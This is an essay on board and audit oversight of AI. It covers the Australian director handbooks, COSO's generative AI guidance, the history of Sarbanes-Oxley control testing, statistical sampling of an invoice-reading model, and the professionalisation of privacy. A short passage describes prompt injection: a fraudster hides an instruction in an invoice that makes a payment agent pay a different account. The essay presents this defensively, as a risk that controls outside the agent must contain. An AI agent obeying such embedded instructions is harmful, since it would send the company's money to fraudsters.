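The AICD has published two quite different editions of its AI handbook. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute (HTI) wrote the first, in June 2024, for directors of Australia's 300 largest listed companies that use AI rather than develop it. Only the two partners signed its foreword. This edition described eight elements of "safe and responsible" governance, from roles and skills to monitoring, and came with a separate introduction to AI and a checklist for small businesses and charities.

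The best feature of the AICD's list of questions for directors was a traffic-light system. After each group of questions, the AICD described answers that should worry a director. If responsibility for AI rests entirely with technical teams or junior managers, for instance, the light is amber and the director should probe further. If management cannot confirm where and why the company uses AI, the light is red. Because the list describes bad answers, a director with no technical background can use it.

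The second edition appeared in June 2026. HTI supplied three of its four named co-authors, and the two partners consulted directors, regulators, academics and industry experts. The eight elements gave way to a four-part "operating model" that HTI had developed while advising organisations:

- **Strategy** covers what the company wants from AI, how much risk it will accept, and what money and staff it has.
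- **Structure** covers who is accountable, who decides, and what reaches the board.
- **Practices** covers legal compliance, risk management and policies, including a register of AI systems.
- **Enablers** covers infrastructure, staff training and consultation with the people affected.

Each part ends with four questions for directors and four "red flags", such as adopting AI agents without rigorous controls. The amber and red answers no longer appear. The section on suppliers is more concrete. The AICD suggests that boards find out how the company tested a vendor's product before adopting it, what fallback exists if the product fails, and whether the contract requires the vendor to report incidents and lets the customer run tests.

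This time the minister for industry and innovation, Tim Ayres, wrote a foreword. He holds boards ultimately accountable for how their organisations adopt AI and for the outcomes. He also warns of the "silent yet equally dangerous" risk of being left behind, and says that firms that failed to grapple with earlier technologies withered. An industry minister has good reason to make that argument, but a safety regulator would probably have put the emphasis elsewhere. A director could conclude from the foreword that the government is as worried about slow adoption as about harm.

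### Case studies and returns

The new edition includes case studies of five organisations, which have taken different approaches. Commonwealth Bank has a committee that challenges and advises on higher-risk uses of AI. Atlassian, a software company, asks teams to complete a review before they deploy AI, and found that people filled in a short, plain form more accurately than a long one. Westpac, another bank, runs a monthly council where staff demonstrate AI tools to the executive team. The council deliberately does not make risk decisions, and the bank's board gets a quarterly update. Canteen, a charity for young people affected by cancer, set up a committee for 12 months to establish limits on AI use and consult its members.

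Both editions describe Telstra, the telecommunications company. In 2024 it had a council of experts from across the business that met every fortnight. The council reviewed any AI system likely to have more than a low impact on people, and referred cases to an executive council when it could not agree or the risk was high. Significant risks went to the audit and risk committee, which briefed the board twice a year. By 2026 Telstra had replaced the expert council because it overlapped with existing functions and there were concerns it could not keep up. The new body looks only at risks specific to AI and leaves privacy and security to the teams that already check them. After Telstra made a module on responsible AI a condition of using Microsoft's Copilot assistant, staff completed training more than 18,000 times.

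All five are company success stories, and none includes a system that a board or committee stopped. The accounts come from the organisations themselves or from HTI's work with them. They are useful examples of how to set up a committee, but a director would learn more from one case in which a committee rejected a proposal and the business had to accept the decision.

The wholly new part of the second edition covers returns on investment. It notes that some studies found no tangible effect on profit at 80% of organisations using generative AI. The AICD advises boards to judge specific uses of AI instead of AI in general, and to expect costs and benefits to change as a project moves from experiment to integration to wider use. At the later stages, it advises boards to check how many of the intended users use the system, whether local improvements carry through to the whole organisation, and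 whether the system is accurate enough to rely on.

It makes sense to cover returns in a guide on risk, because directors already know how to question an investment, and a project with no clear purpose or measure of success is hard to control. The AICD also points out that a system which creates large legal or reputational risks may destroy value. Yet it is now more precise about measuring returns than harm. It names three things to test for returns, but leaves the board and management to choose the indicators and frequency of risk reports.

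### NACD turns to AI

NACD first addressed AI in its cyber handbook, whose 2023 edition included a tool on board decisions about the general use of AI. In 2024, an NACD commission published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, which treated AI as part of the wider job of overseeing technology. Among other things, it recommended that boards settle which technology decisions belong to them and which to management, and that they evaluate their own directors' proficiency. That evaluation is close to what NACD had not wanted companies to disclose publicly.

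NACD's 2026 *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* has 15 tools, including some on emerging technology, and adds activities and signs of success for each of its six principles. Like the Australian guide, it is free to anyone.

The AICD published a separate guide to AI, written mostly by a university institute with technical and legal expertise, while NACD has added AI to its work on technology and cyber risk. A separate guide has more room for topics such as discrimination and jobs, which a cyber handbook would probably leave out. But a director is more likely to use a familiar handbook every year, and many boards will assign AI and cyber risk to the same committee anyway.

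### What a usable guide needs

A director reads a guide before a meeting, then asks a question and hears the answer from a manager who knows far more. The guide has to help at each of these points, so anyone commissioning or judging a guide can apply four tests to it.

The guide should tell the board to name the person who answers for AI and the board committee that person reports to. The AICD and the British code both do something like this. If a guide says only that "the organisation" should manage AI risk, no particular person has to come to the meeting prepared.

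Directors learn more from questions that can have a bad answer. "Do we take AI safety seriously?" will always get a yes. The traffic lights in the first Australian edition were valuable because they showed directors which answers should worry them.

Directors need to ask for written records as well as conversations: a list of AI systems, test results for the riskiest ones, incidents and near misses since the last meeting, and cases in which staff overrode a system. Without these records, a board depends on what managers choose to mention.

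The guide should make the board decide in advance what must be escalated to it, how fast, and by whom. Telstra's 2024 rule that anything above low impact went to its council is an example from inside a company. The AICD's second edition lists a failure to escalate AI risks "in a timely way" as a red flag but does not define "timely".

Guides most often fail on the last two. Authors write for thousands of boards at once, so they choose sensible questions that fit all of them but that a company can answer without changing anything. They leave out thresholds for a similar reason, since any number would be wrong for some boards. The British approach avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a tolerance but letting each board set its value.

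An institute's income from courses can also affect what its guide contains. The AICD's guide refers directors to its webinars and to a short course on AI that it runs with the University of Sydney and the consulting firm Deloitte. NACD sells a directors' certification with a continuing education requirement. Institutes need income, and a director who has read a good guide may well want a course. But an institute that sells courses benefits when readers decide they need to learn more, and not when they decide to reject a project. One way to check for this influence is to see whether a director could use the guide at the next meeting without buying anything else.

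### Literacy or thresholds first

Director institutes have a serious reply to these criticisms. A board that doesn't understand AI cannot choose a sensible threshold, so it will copy one from a consultant or accept whatever management proposes. Once a threshold is set, people may focus on meeting it and stop thinking about risks that fall outside it. On this view, boards need to learn about AI first, and should begin with broad questions that start a conversation. NACD defends its general principles on similar grounds. The AICD says directors need a "minimum viable understanding" of AI, and Westpac's programme for its board and executives likewise covers culture and responsible AI before the technical material.

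The reply is right about outside thresholds that nobody on the board could defend, but it is a weaker argument for leaving thresholds out of a guide. Boards routinely approve borrowing or spending limits that specialists have proposed, and directors learn a good deal from asking why a limit is set where it is. A director who asks why an incident has to affect 500 customers before the board hears about it will find out how the company counts incidents, and may discover that it doesn't count them. Literacy also goes out of date, as the AICD's early rewrite showed, whereas a rule that any unauthorised payment by an AI system must be reported to the chair within a day would not have needed rewriting.

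The British code lists director training and tolerances as separate actions and doesn't require either to come first. No study in this field compares boards that began with training to boards that began with thresholds, so the choice rests on judgement. Because a board can take a long time to become literate in the subject, it seems better to set a rough threshold early and revise it as directors learn.

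### One question, rewritten

The second Australian edition includes this question for directors: "What controls are in place to manage agentic risks?" It deals with the right subject, but a manager can answer it truthfully with a list of policies, and the directors will be no better able to judge whether the policies work. A board at a bank or retailer could ask this instead:

> Which of our AI agents can move money, change customer records or write to people outside the company without someone approving each action? Who in management is accountable for each agent? How often has an agent acted outside its permissions since our last meeting, and how do we know? If an agent causes an unauthorised payment or wrongly changes more than 100 customer records, who tells the chair within 24 hours?

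The first sentence produces a list, if the company has one. The second names a person for every item on it. The third covers the number of incidents and how they were counted, because a report of zero incidents means little if nobody keeps logs. The last sets a trigger, and its figures of 100 records and 24 hours are only illustrations that each board should replace with its own. A small charity with one chatbot might need a much shorter version, perhaps covering only who is responsible for the chatbot and what mistake would make them switch it off.

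The longer question takes more preparation, and management may not be able to answer it at first. If so, the board has learned something it would not have learned from the original question, and it can ask for a date for the answer. A rule-maker working with an institute could offer to draft two or three such questions for the next edition, since it knows which incidents it wants to hear about and the institute knows how directors talk.

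## Turning an expectation into controls that auditors can test

A board that asks how often an AI agent acted outside its permissions has to trust the answer unless auditors can check it. They can do so only if someone has first defined the control, what counts as a failure and which records to keep. American accountants, legislators and regulators took thirty years to settle those points for financial reporting, from a law in 1977 to a workable auditing standard in 2007.

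### A framework with no law behind it

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required US public companies to have controls that gave "reasonable assurances" that transactions were recorded properly. Congress did not describe those controls, and no outsider had to report on whether a company had them.

In 1985 five private associations sponsored a commission on fraudulent financial reporting, led by James Treadway, a former SEC commissioner. The associations represented accounting academics, finance executives, management accountants, public accountants (through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, or AICPA) and internal auditors (through the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA). In its 1987 report, the commission urged its sponsors to agree on one meaning of "internal control", a term that companies, auditors and regulators used differently. They did so through the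 Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which published its *Internal Control – Integrated Framework* in 1992.

The COSO framework has five components, which can be illustrated by a company that pays suppliers. Managers make clear who may spend money and that they will not tolerate fraud (control environment). They consider what could go wrong, such as an employee inventing a supplier (risk assessment). A second person approves each payment (control activities) after seeing the order and the delivery note (information and communication). Later, someone checks that the approvals happened (monitoring activities). COSO revised the framework in 2013 and set out 17 principles under the five components. Because each organisation writes its own controls, the framework has remained in use through several generations of technology.

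But COSO could not make anyone use it. In *SOX after Ten Years*, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) review more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that followed, and point out that many companies still lacked the controls Congress had demanded in 1977.

### Section 404 brings in the auditor

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404(a) requires a public company's management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls, a process called attestation. A company may not call its controls effective if it finds a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could let a significant error into the accounts.

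Coates and Srinivasan explain that a company may keep a control system its auditor considers weak, provided it discloses the weakness. Congress did not require companies to fix such weaknesses, but relied on investors, lenders and the threat of lawsuits to push them to do so.

In 2003 the SEC also required management to assess its controls against a suitable, recognised framework from a body that had followed due process, including public comment, and it named COSO's as one that qualified. COSO's framework, which private associations had written a decade earlier, thus became the usual standard in annual reports. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* still describes it as the most commonly used framework for this purpose.

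In 2004 a new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), issued a standard on how auditors should test the controls. Auditors performed elaborate "walk-throughs", following transactions through a company's systems from beginning to end, and companies complained loudly about the work and the bills. The PCAOB replaced the standard in 2007, allowing auditors to combine the control work with the ordinary audit, concentrate on the biggest risks, do less at simpler companies, and use work others had already done. Most companies in a large SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by a quarter or more. Another study in the review found that fees matched the risk of fraud more closely after 2007, falling for low-risk clients and rising for high-risk ones.

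This division of labour is worth copying for AI. COSO described good control, the SEC said who must report on it, and the PCAOB said how to test it. When the testing turned out to be too expensive, the PCAOB could change it without amending the Act or the framework.

### Why Congress replaced self-regulation

Before 2002, states licensed auditors, and the profession largely policed itself. A part-time Public Oversight Board oversaw the audit firms from 1978, but Coates and Srinivasan write that the firms dominated it and that it had little authority. The firms also had a financial reason to be lenient with their clients. In 2002, about 51% of the fees from their audit clients were for other services, such as consulting, and an auditor who upset a client's managers could lose both kinds of work.

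Congress banned many of those services, and the share fell to about 21% by 2005. Congress also moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from managers to an independent audit committee of the board. Legislators could not write detailed auditing standards themselves, so they needed another body to do it, and they did not choose the SEC or the AICPA.

The PCAOB is a private non-profit corporation with public powers to register audit firms, set their standards, inspect their work and discipline them. The SEC appoints its five directors, only two of whom are auditors, and approves its budget and rules. It is funded by compulsory fees on companies and audit firms, so it does not depend on members who could leave. By 2014 it had more than 600 staff and a budget of $180 million. The Supreme Court largely upheld this design in 2010 but made it easier for the SEC to remove directors.

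A public board protects a standard from the profession better than a part-time committee did, but the PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its members, so its strictness can change with the government. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule, adopted two years earlier, that required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its chair also planned to revamp inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and in August the board was preparing to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). The SEC approved the amended quality-control standard in November, with a starting date of 15 December (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

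### What the tests cost and what they achieved

Simple before-and-after comparisons exaggerate the cost of section 404, because audit fees were already rising before 2002 and some companies were only catching up with the 1977 law. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) instead compares companies just above and just below a threshold of $75 million of shares in public hands. Only those below it could delay compliance. Since the two groups are otherwise much alike, a sudden difference between them at the threshold probably comes from the rule.

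Complying with the rule in 2004 raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for the average company in the sample, whose market value was roughly $135 million. Companies that complied reported more cautious earnings. Iliev concluded that, on balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms. These estimates cover the first year under the PCAOB's original, more laborious standard, and they do not apply to large companies, which are most of those subject to the rule.

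Surveys of companies suggest that the cost fell as everyone gained experience. McCallen and three colleagues found otherwise in a 2019 paper, which they summarised on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies with between $25 million and $125 million of public shares from 2004 to 2015, again using the $75 million line. Companies subject to section 404(b) paid 50% more in audit fees and had 25% higher overheads than those that were not. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly its early level from 2011, after regulators had pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly.

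GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Congress's audit office, gives a more recent and lower figure. It followed 96 companies from 2019 to 2023 and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Ann Wagner, the member of Congress who requested the study, cited a much higher cost at a hearing, saying it can exceed $1 million a year, according to Ho in *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. GAO counted only audit fees, and its sample does not represent all companies.

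The benefits are less clear. McCallen and colleagues found no evidence that the auditor's opinion made accounts more reliable, or that the weaknesses audited companies disclosed gave better warning of later corrections. However, in a 2013 GAO survey, which Coates and Srinivasan cite, 80% of company officials said attestation had improved the quality of their controls, though only 30% said it had raised investors' confidence in their company.

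Both findings can be true. McCallen and colleagues compared companies with and without an auditor's opinion, but both groups had to assess their own controls from 2007, and the PCAOB oversaw all their auditors. If those reforms improved accounts everywhere, a comparison across the $75 million line would not show it. The result still counts against requiring the auditor's opinion, the most expensive part of the system, at least for small companies. Evidence on wider harm is mixed. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (2018) found fewer patents at companies above the line, while another study at the same threshold found that investment had fallen equally on both sides.

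In May 2026, the SEC proposed to remove the auditor's opinion for most companies. The requirement would apply only to companies with at least $2 billion of public shares for two consecutive years (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan, calculates that about 81% of the domestic companies in the SEC's analysis would be exempt by default. Citing the Financial Times, Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that audit firms want to protect more than $400 million in fees that the change would put at risk. Auditors who call for compulsory AI audits will have a similar financial interest.

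### COSO turns to generative AI

In February 2026 COSO published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), its guidance on systems that generate text, images or code. Three academics, a managing director at the audit firm EY and a finance director at Meta helped write it. The guidance keeps the five components and 17 principles of COSO's internal control framework and explains how each applies to generative AI. For instance, to meet the principle on structure and responsibility, a company should give every tool a named owner with the authority to change it. Under the principle on significant change, it should reassess a system before a new model or prompt affects operations.

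The guidance sorts systems by what they do, because it is hard to tell a product's risks from its name. The table lists the guidance's eight types of capability, with an example and a suggested control for each.

| Capability | Example | A suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| **Extracting data** | Taking details from customers' emails | A person reviews fields where the model reports low confidence |
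| **Transforming data** | Standardising product categories | Staff compare the data before and after |
| **Processing transactions** | Matching invoices to purchase orders | Staff periodically redo the matching by hand |
| **Running workflows** | An agent prepares a reconciliation and assigns follow-up tasks | Staff simulate changes before they go live |
| **Forecasting and judgement** | Predicting customer demand | Staff compare forecasts with what happened |
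| **Monitoring** | Spotting signs of equipment failure | Rules that silence alerts expire automatically |
| **Retrieving and summarising** | Condensing a new regulation | Staff check that the sources are complete and current |
| **Working with people** | Writing code that a programmer reviews | Someone verifies output before it enters official records |

Throughout, Emett and colleagues advise companies to treat a model's output as a claim that needs evidence. They also address what happens when AI is part of the control itself, a problem that will matter more to auditors each year. Suppose a model matches accounting entries to supporting documents. If a manager approves the entries by looking only at the model's output, the company is relying on AI and must keep evidence to the same standard as for any other financial control, including the prompt, the model version and the reason for choosing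 the sample. If the manager redoes some or all of the matches, the company may need less evidence about the model.

The document is guidance, not a COSO framework, which affects what an auditor can demand. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), COSO develops its frameworks through a formal process to set authoritative expectations, whereas guidance helps people apply them. The 2026 document does not update the 2013 framework or list every risk and control, and Deloitte also advises against treating it as a rulebook. Yet Emett and colleagues call the controls under each capability "minimum control expectations". An auditor can't fail a company merely for omitting one of these controls, but can ask how else the company meets the underlying principle.

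A rule-maker can issue guidance more quickly than it can revise a framework. Guidance also spreads easily. Two of COSO's sponsors announced its generative AI guidance directly to their members, the AICPA in the Journal of Accountancy article *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI* and the IIA in its magazine article *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026). The guidance's main limit is that COSO defines risk by the organisation's own objectives. A company will assess harm to outsiders if a law, a contract or its own policy makes that an objective. Otherwise, it could follow the guidance well and still pay little attention to people its AI system hurts.

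### Internal auditors and their readiness

The IIA wrote its first AI framework in 2017. Six years later, after chatbots had arrived, the IIA's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* judged it still largely useful. The current version (The IIA, 2024) contains an introduction to AI, advice on finding out how an organisation uses it, the framework itself, and a practitioner's guide with a glossary. The framework covers governance, management and internal audit, and draws on the IIA's Three Lines Model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee it and those who audit both. It also refers auditors to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* describes newer questionnaires for management, risk staff, audit committees and boards.

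ISACA, the association for information systems auditors, takes a more technical approach. Its AI audit toolkit lists controls that an auditor can check one by one. The toolkit suits an auditor who has to examine access rights, logs and changes to a model, while a COSO document is a better starting point for a finance department. ISACA has also offered a specialist certificate in AI audit since 2025.

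Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times* reported in November 2025 on a survey of more than 200 heads of internal audit. Only 28% were confident that they could audit AI risks effectively, and 63% said their organisation had no formal framework or risk appetite for AI. The survey came from AuditBoard, which sells AI-powered software to audit teams and benefits when they feel unprepared. The 28% figure is still plausible, because it is hard to audit a system against rules the company has not written.

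Some internal audit departments are also short of money. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026), produced in partnership with the company Optro, surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025. Thirty percent said their funding was insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier, and the share reporting budget cuts rose from 11% to 19%. Departments at companies subject to Sarbanes-Oxley also spend much of their effort on financial reporting, which leaves less time for new subjects. Both surveys asked auditors for their opinions and did not test their skills, so the results cannot show how well auditors would do if they tried.

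### One control in full

The public expectation might be that organisations should "ensure AI systems are accurate", which nobody can test as written. Extracting data from invoices is a good test case for turning it into a control. Suppose a company receives 40,000 invoices a month, and a model reads each one and enters the amount in the accounts. For this kind of task, Emett and colleagues suggest checking a sample for accuracy every month.

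The company first has to define an error. It could say that an error is any invoice where the amount in the accounts differs from the total payable on the document. This settles some awkward cases in advance. A wrong currency counts, and so does a correct subtotal entered in place of the total, but a misspelt supplier's name does not. The company then sets a tolerance, say that fewer than 5% of invoices may be wrong, and writes the control:

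Each month the accounts payable manager draws 59 invoices at random from all those the model read, compares each recorded amount with the invoice, and keeps the results. If any amount is wrong, staff check every new invoice by hand until the manager has found and corrected the cause.

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the model is just bad enough to fail, with exactly 5% of amounts wrong. Each invoice drawn at random then has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each invoice:

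58 invoices: 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051

59 invoices: 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If a model gets 5% or more of invoices wrong, a sample of 59 would be error-free less than 5% of the time. Auditors therefore say that 59 items without an error support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence. The confidence level describes how often the method would let a bad model through, not the chance that this model is good.

A stricter tolerance needs a larger sample. The manager needs 299 invoices without an error to support "under 1%" and 2,995 to support "under 0.1%". One error in 59 doesn't prove that the model breaches the 5% limit, but it raises the highest error rate consistent with the sample to about 7.8%. To allow one error and still support the 5% claim, the manager would have needed to plan for 93 invoices. The manager has to set the sample size and the number of errors allowed before drawing the sample, because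 someone who keeps drawing new samples until one is clean will eventually pass almost any model. The test can also reject a good model, since one that gets 1% of invoices wrong will produce at least one error in 59 about 45% of the time.

An internal or external auditor then tests the control as well as the model. The auditor picks several months, confirms that the manager sampled invoices from the full list, repeats some of the comparisons, and checks what happened after an error. If the record shows a wrong amount in March and no manual checks in April, the control failed, even if the model was accurate for the rest of the year. The company can do all this without the vendor's help and without knowing how the developer trained the model.

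### What a clean sample misses

An error rate below 5% could still mean nearly 2,000 wrong invoices a month. It is also an average, so the rate for some kinds of invoice could be much higher. In one of the cases that Emett and colleagues describe, a tool that found clauses in contracts was accurate on clean PDFs and much worse on scanned faxes. If 3% of a company's invoices were faxes and the model misread half of them, the overall error rate would be 1.5%, and a sample of 59 invoices would contain no errors about 41% of the time. The remedy is to sample faxes separately.

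The result also applies only to the model that read those invoices. In the same case, a vendor's update made the tool less accurate, and the legal team restored the old version within 24 hours of noticing. But the team monitored the tool quarterly, so such a fault could go unnoticed for almost three months. A company that buys its model needs the vendor to announce changes, and should draw a new sample after each one.

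Rare, large errors are even harder to find. If the model misplaces the decimal point in four of the 40,000 invoices, the chance that the sample includes one of them is about 1 in 170. Auditors often give every dollar an equal chance of selection, so that large recorded amounts are more likely to be sampled. That works when the model turns $12,500 into $1,250,000, but not when it does the reverse, because the recorded amount is then small. Comparing every invoice with its purchase order would catch both kinds of error.

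Sampling is unreliable when the AI system can take actions. An agent might read an invoice, update the supplier's bank details and send the money. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the agent pay a different account, an attack called prompt injection. Testing 59 clean invoices from honest suppliers does not measure that risk, because the attacker chooses when the error happens. The auditor should instead test what the agent is able to do. The payment system could refuse to pay a new bank account until a person has telephoned the supplier, and the auditor could submit a fake invoice to see whether it does. Auditors have long accepted a very small number of tests for a rule that ordinary software applies the same way every time, as long as nobody can change the software unnoticed. The agent's behaviour varies, so a few tests of it are not enough, and the limit has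 to be enforced outside it.

### Do auditors test what matters?

Critics say that auditors prefer whatever leaves a document behind, and experience with section 404 partly supports them. In a poll described in Accounting Today's *SOX 404, 302 Compliance Offers "Proportional Value"*, companies rated the cost of documenting their controls substantially higher than its usefulness for managing risk. In AuditBoard's survey, most internal auditors felt "confined by a compliance-driven identity". AI controls will also produce many documents. Emett and colleagues list policies, registers, logs and sign-off records as evidence. They say the goal is "traceability, not paperwork", but a busy auditor may find it easier to confirm that an AI committee met than to ask whether it ever stopped anything. Audits may never cover the most important decision, whether to use a system at all.

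Defenders of testing reply that companies ignore expectations that nobody can test. Strong evidence supports this view. Many companies did not comply with the 1977 law in the 25 years before auditors had to give an opinion, and McCallen and colleagues found that spending on controls slackened and then recovered when regulators pressed auditors to look harder. But the same researchers found no gain in the reliability of accounts. Testing reliably gets a company's attention, but whether it achieves more than that depends on what the auditor tests.

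Auditors should test results wherever someone can define a failure, and accept documents only where nobody can. For example, if a person is expected to review an AI system's decisions, auditors can add some decisions known to be wrong to the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer approves. Checking for the reviewer's signature is easier, but a reviewer who approves everything would pass that check.

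## Training and certifying the people who apply the guidance

Guides and controls work only if people can apply them, so professional associations also run courses, set exams and award certificates. A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or may never have learned to recognize a wrong decision. Privacy is the closest precedent for AI. In about twenty years, privacy work went from a job that barely existed to an occupation with its own association, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which now also certifies people in AI governance.

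### How privacy became an occupation

In 1994 H. Jeff Smith published a study of how seven US companies handled personal information. Middle managers were dealing with it on their own, and one told Smith that "we don't usually know the right answer, we just try something". But within two decades, as Bamberger and Mulligan describe in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), large companies had appointed chief privacy officers, law and audit firms were selling privacy services, and the IAPP had more than 12,000 members.

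The IAPP has tracked the growth of privacy jobs through its own surveys. In its *2010 Global Privacy Leader's Salary Survey* (2010), 73% of the heads of privacy who responded had the title of chief privacy officer. Four years later, its *Governance Report 2014* (2014) projected that the thousand largest US companies would add 950 full-time privacy staff in a year, and another 2,200 people with privacy as part of their job. The projection extrapolates from companies' stated hiring plans, and neither survey would have reached companies with no privacy staff to answer it.

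The United States had no general privacy law to explain this growth, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, had broad power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. From 1995 the FTC held workshops on privacy, published guidance and brought cases, some against companies that had disclosed what they were doing. By 2011, 45 states also required companies to tell people when their data had leaked, which made these lapses public. Executives now faced a risk that no rulebook described, and one privacy officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and left the officer to say what that meant.

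The EU later wrote the post into law through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, as must companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. German law had required something similar for years. The GDPR thus added a source of demand for privacy staff that didn't depend on how much an executive worried about the regulator.

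### Why vague law could deepen practice

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, both at Berkeley, studied what companies did about privacy, as opposed to what the law said. They began with US companies in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and published their full comparison as a book in 2015. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove in an interview that they had questioned chief privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the UK, as well as regulators, and engineers at the officers' firms. By 2013 they had done more than sixty interviews, most lasting around two hours.

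American privacy officers said the law set a minimum and gave little help with new products. They thought more about what customers would expect and what might damage trust. Many belonged to senior management and spent about half their time with people outside the company, including regulators, campaigners and other privacy officers. They also put trained staff inside business units. One company had twenty people working only on privacy and 300 more who dealt with it in their own departments.

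Leading German companies worked in much the same way, although Germany has some of the strictest privacy law in the world. In Spain and France, privacy mostly stayed with central, often legal, staff who concentrated on registering databases and completing formalities. German officers were confident that they complied with the law, while Spanish and French officers often said full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had worked in all these systems suggested that the Germans understood compliance as a continuing process, while the others understood it as a set of formalities.

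Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the pattern to who has to interpret the rule. A company whose regulator specifies every form needs a lawyer to fill them in, while a company under a broad rule needs someone who can predict what a regulator, a newspaper or a works council (the elected body that represents German employees) will object to. That person must keep up with opinion outside the company and has a claim to be heard inside it. These questions also come up while engineers are designing a product, so the privacy officer needs people working alongside them.

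Privacy officers' professional network reduces what companies spend on research. One officer said there was no hope of getting half a million dollars to research a change that nobody else in the company understood, but that firms with strong programmes, such as Microsoft, shared what they knew. Another said companies share because protecting personal data is worth more to the whole industry than to any one firm. Privacy officers in every country credited the IAPP and local groups with spreading the American model of the job.

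Vagueness was only one factor. Bamberger and Mulligan doubt that companies will pursue aims that conflict with their profits unless they face strong campaigners or a real possibility of a lawsuit. In Germany, works councils and legally protected officers applied some of the same pressure.

There are good reasons not to generalise from these interviews. Bamberger and Mulligan asked experts to name the leaders in the field, most of whom worked at large companies, and they say the answers do not represent firms in general. They checked organisation charts and internal documents to study how companies organise privacy, but did not measure whether people's data was any safer. Privacy professionals also had reason to like the result. The IAPP gave the pair its leadership award in 2016, and in IAPP's *Bamberger, Mulligan talk 'Privacy on the Ground'* Mulligan tells the members that earlier debates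 had overlooked them.

### Professionals who reshape the law

Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, studied the question among employees lower in the company. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2017) accepted that strong privacy officers were pushing their employers, but argued that they could not by themselves make privacy part of a company's routine, because engineers make the design choices. Waldman's later work is much harsher. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) drew on product demonstrations, webinars, and interviews with engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance tools. It concluded that training, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection. Waldman's book *Industry Unbound*, based on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation, follows privacy staff through their working days.

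This draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity, which holds that the organisations under a law help to produce its content. Edelman developed it from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but gave employers little detail on how to comply, so personnel managers and lawyers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. These spread until they looked like the normal way to obey the law. Judges began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed it, sometimes without asking whether they worked, so the profession had in effect changed what the law required.

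Waldman saw the same sequence in privacy. A company appoints an officer, who writes a policy and commissions assessments. When a regulator asks about compliance, the company hands over those documents. This can happen without bad faith. In an interview on TeachPrivacy, Waldman says that most privacy professionals care about privacy but work inside corporate structures that co-opt them and train them in habits that only look protective. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, describes Waldman's book as an account of companies that restrict their privacy staff and use their work to support data collection.

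Waldman's critics have a fair reply. When Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) reported the argument, one specialist called it "a false conclusion" that privacy assessments don't work. Waldman's evidence, like Bamberger and Mulligan's, comes largely from interviews, and finding box-ticking does not show what companies would have done without those procedures. A deeper difficulty is that calling a practice merely symbolic requires an independent account of what the law demands, which is hard to find if professionals have helped to define the law.

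The two sides agree more than it first seems. Bamberger and Mulligan cite a volume Edelman co-edited for the point that ambiguous rules can make organisations pay more attention to the law, because they have to work out what it means. They also describe plenty of paper compliance, which they blame on detailed formal duties like those in France and Spain, whereas Waldman blames companies' freedom to interpret their duties. Who is right in a given case probably depends on whether anyone outside the company can challenge its interpretation, and afford to.

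### How to tell which company you are looking at

Both accounts predict that a company will have a privacy officer, a training programme and a folder of impact assessments, which analyse what a project will do with people's data. Counting these things therefore won't show which account is right. A better test is to compare, for each of the last twenty assessments, the design the team first proposed with the product it launched.

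Suppose an advertising team wants to keep customers' location data for two years. At one company, the assessment rates the risk as medium and recommends a clearer privacy notice, and the team launches as planned. At another, the team cuts the period to thirty days or drops the feature. If assessments regularly lead to changes like the second company's, the officer has influence over the product. Waldman's account fits better if twenty assessments have changed only the wording.

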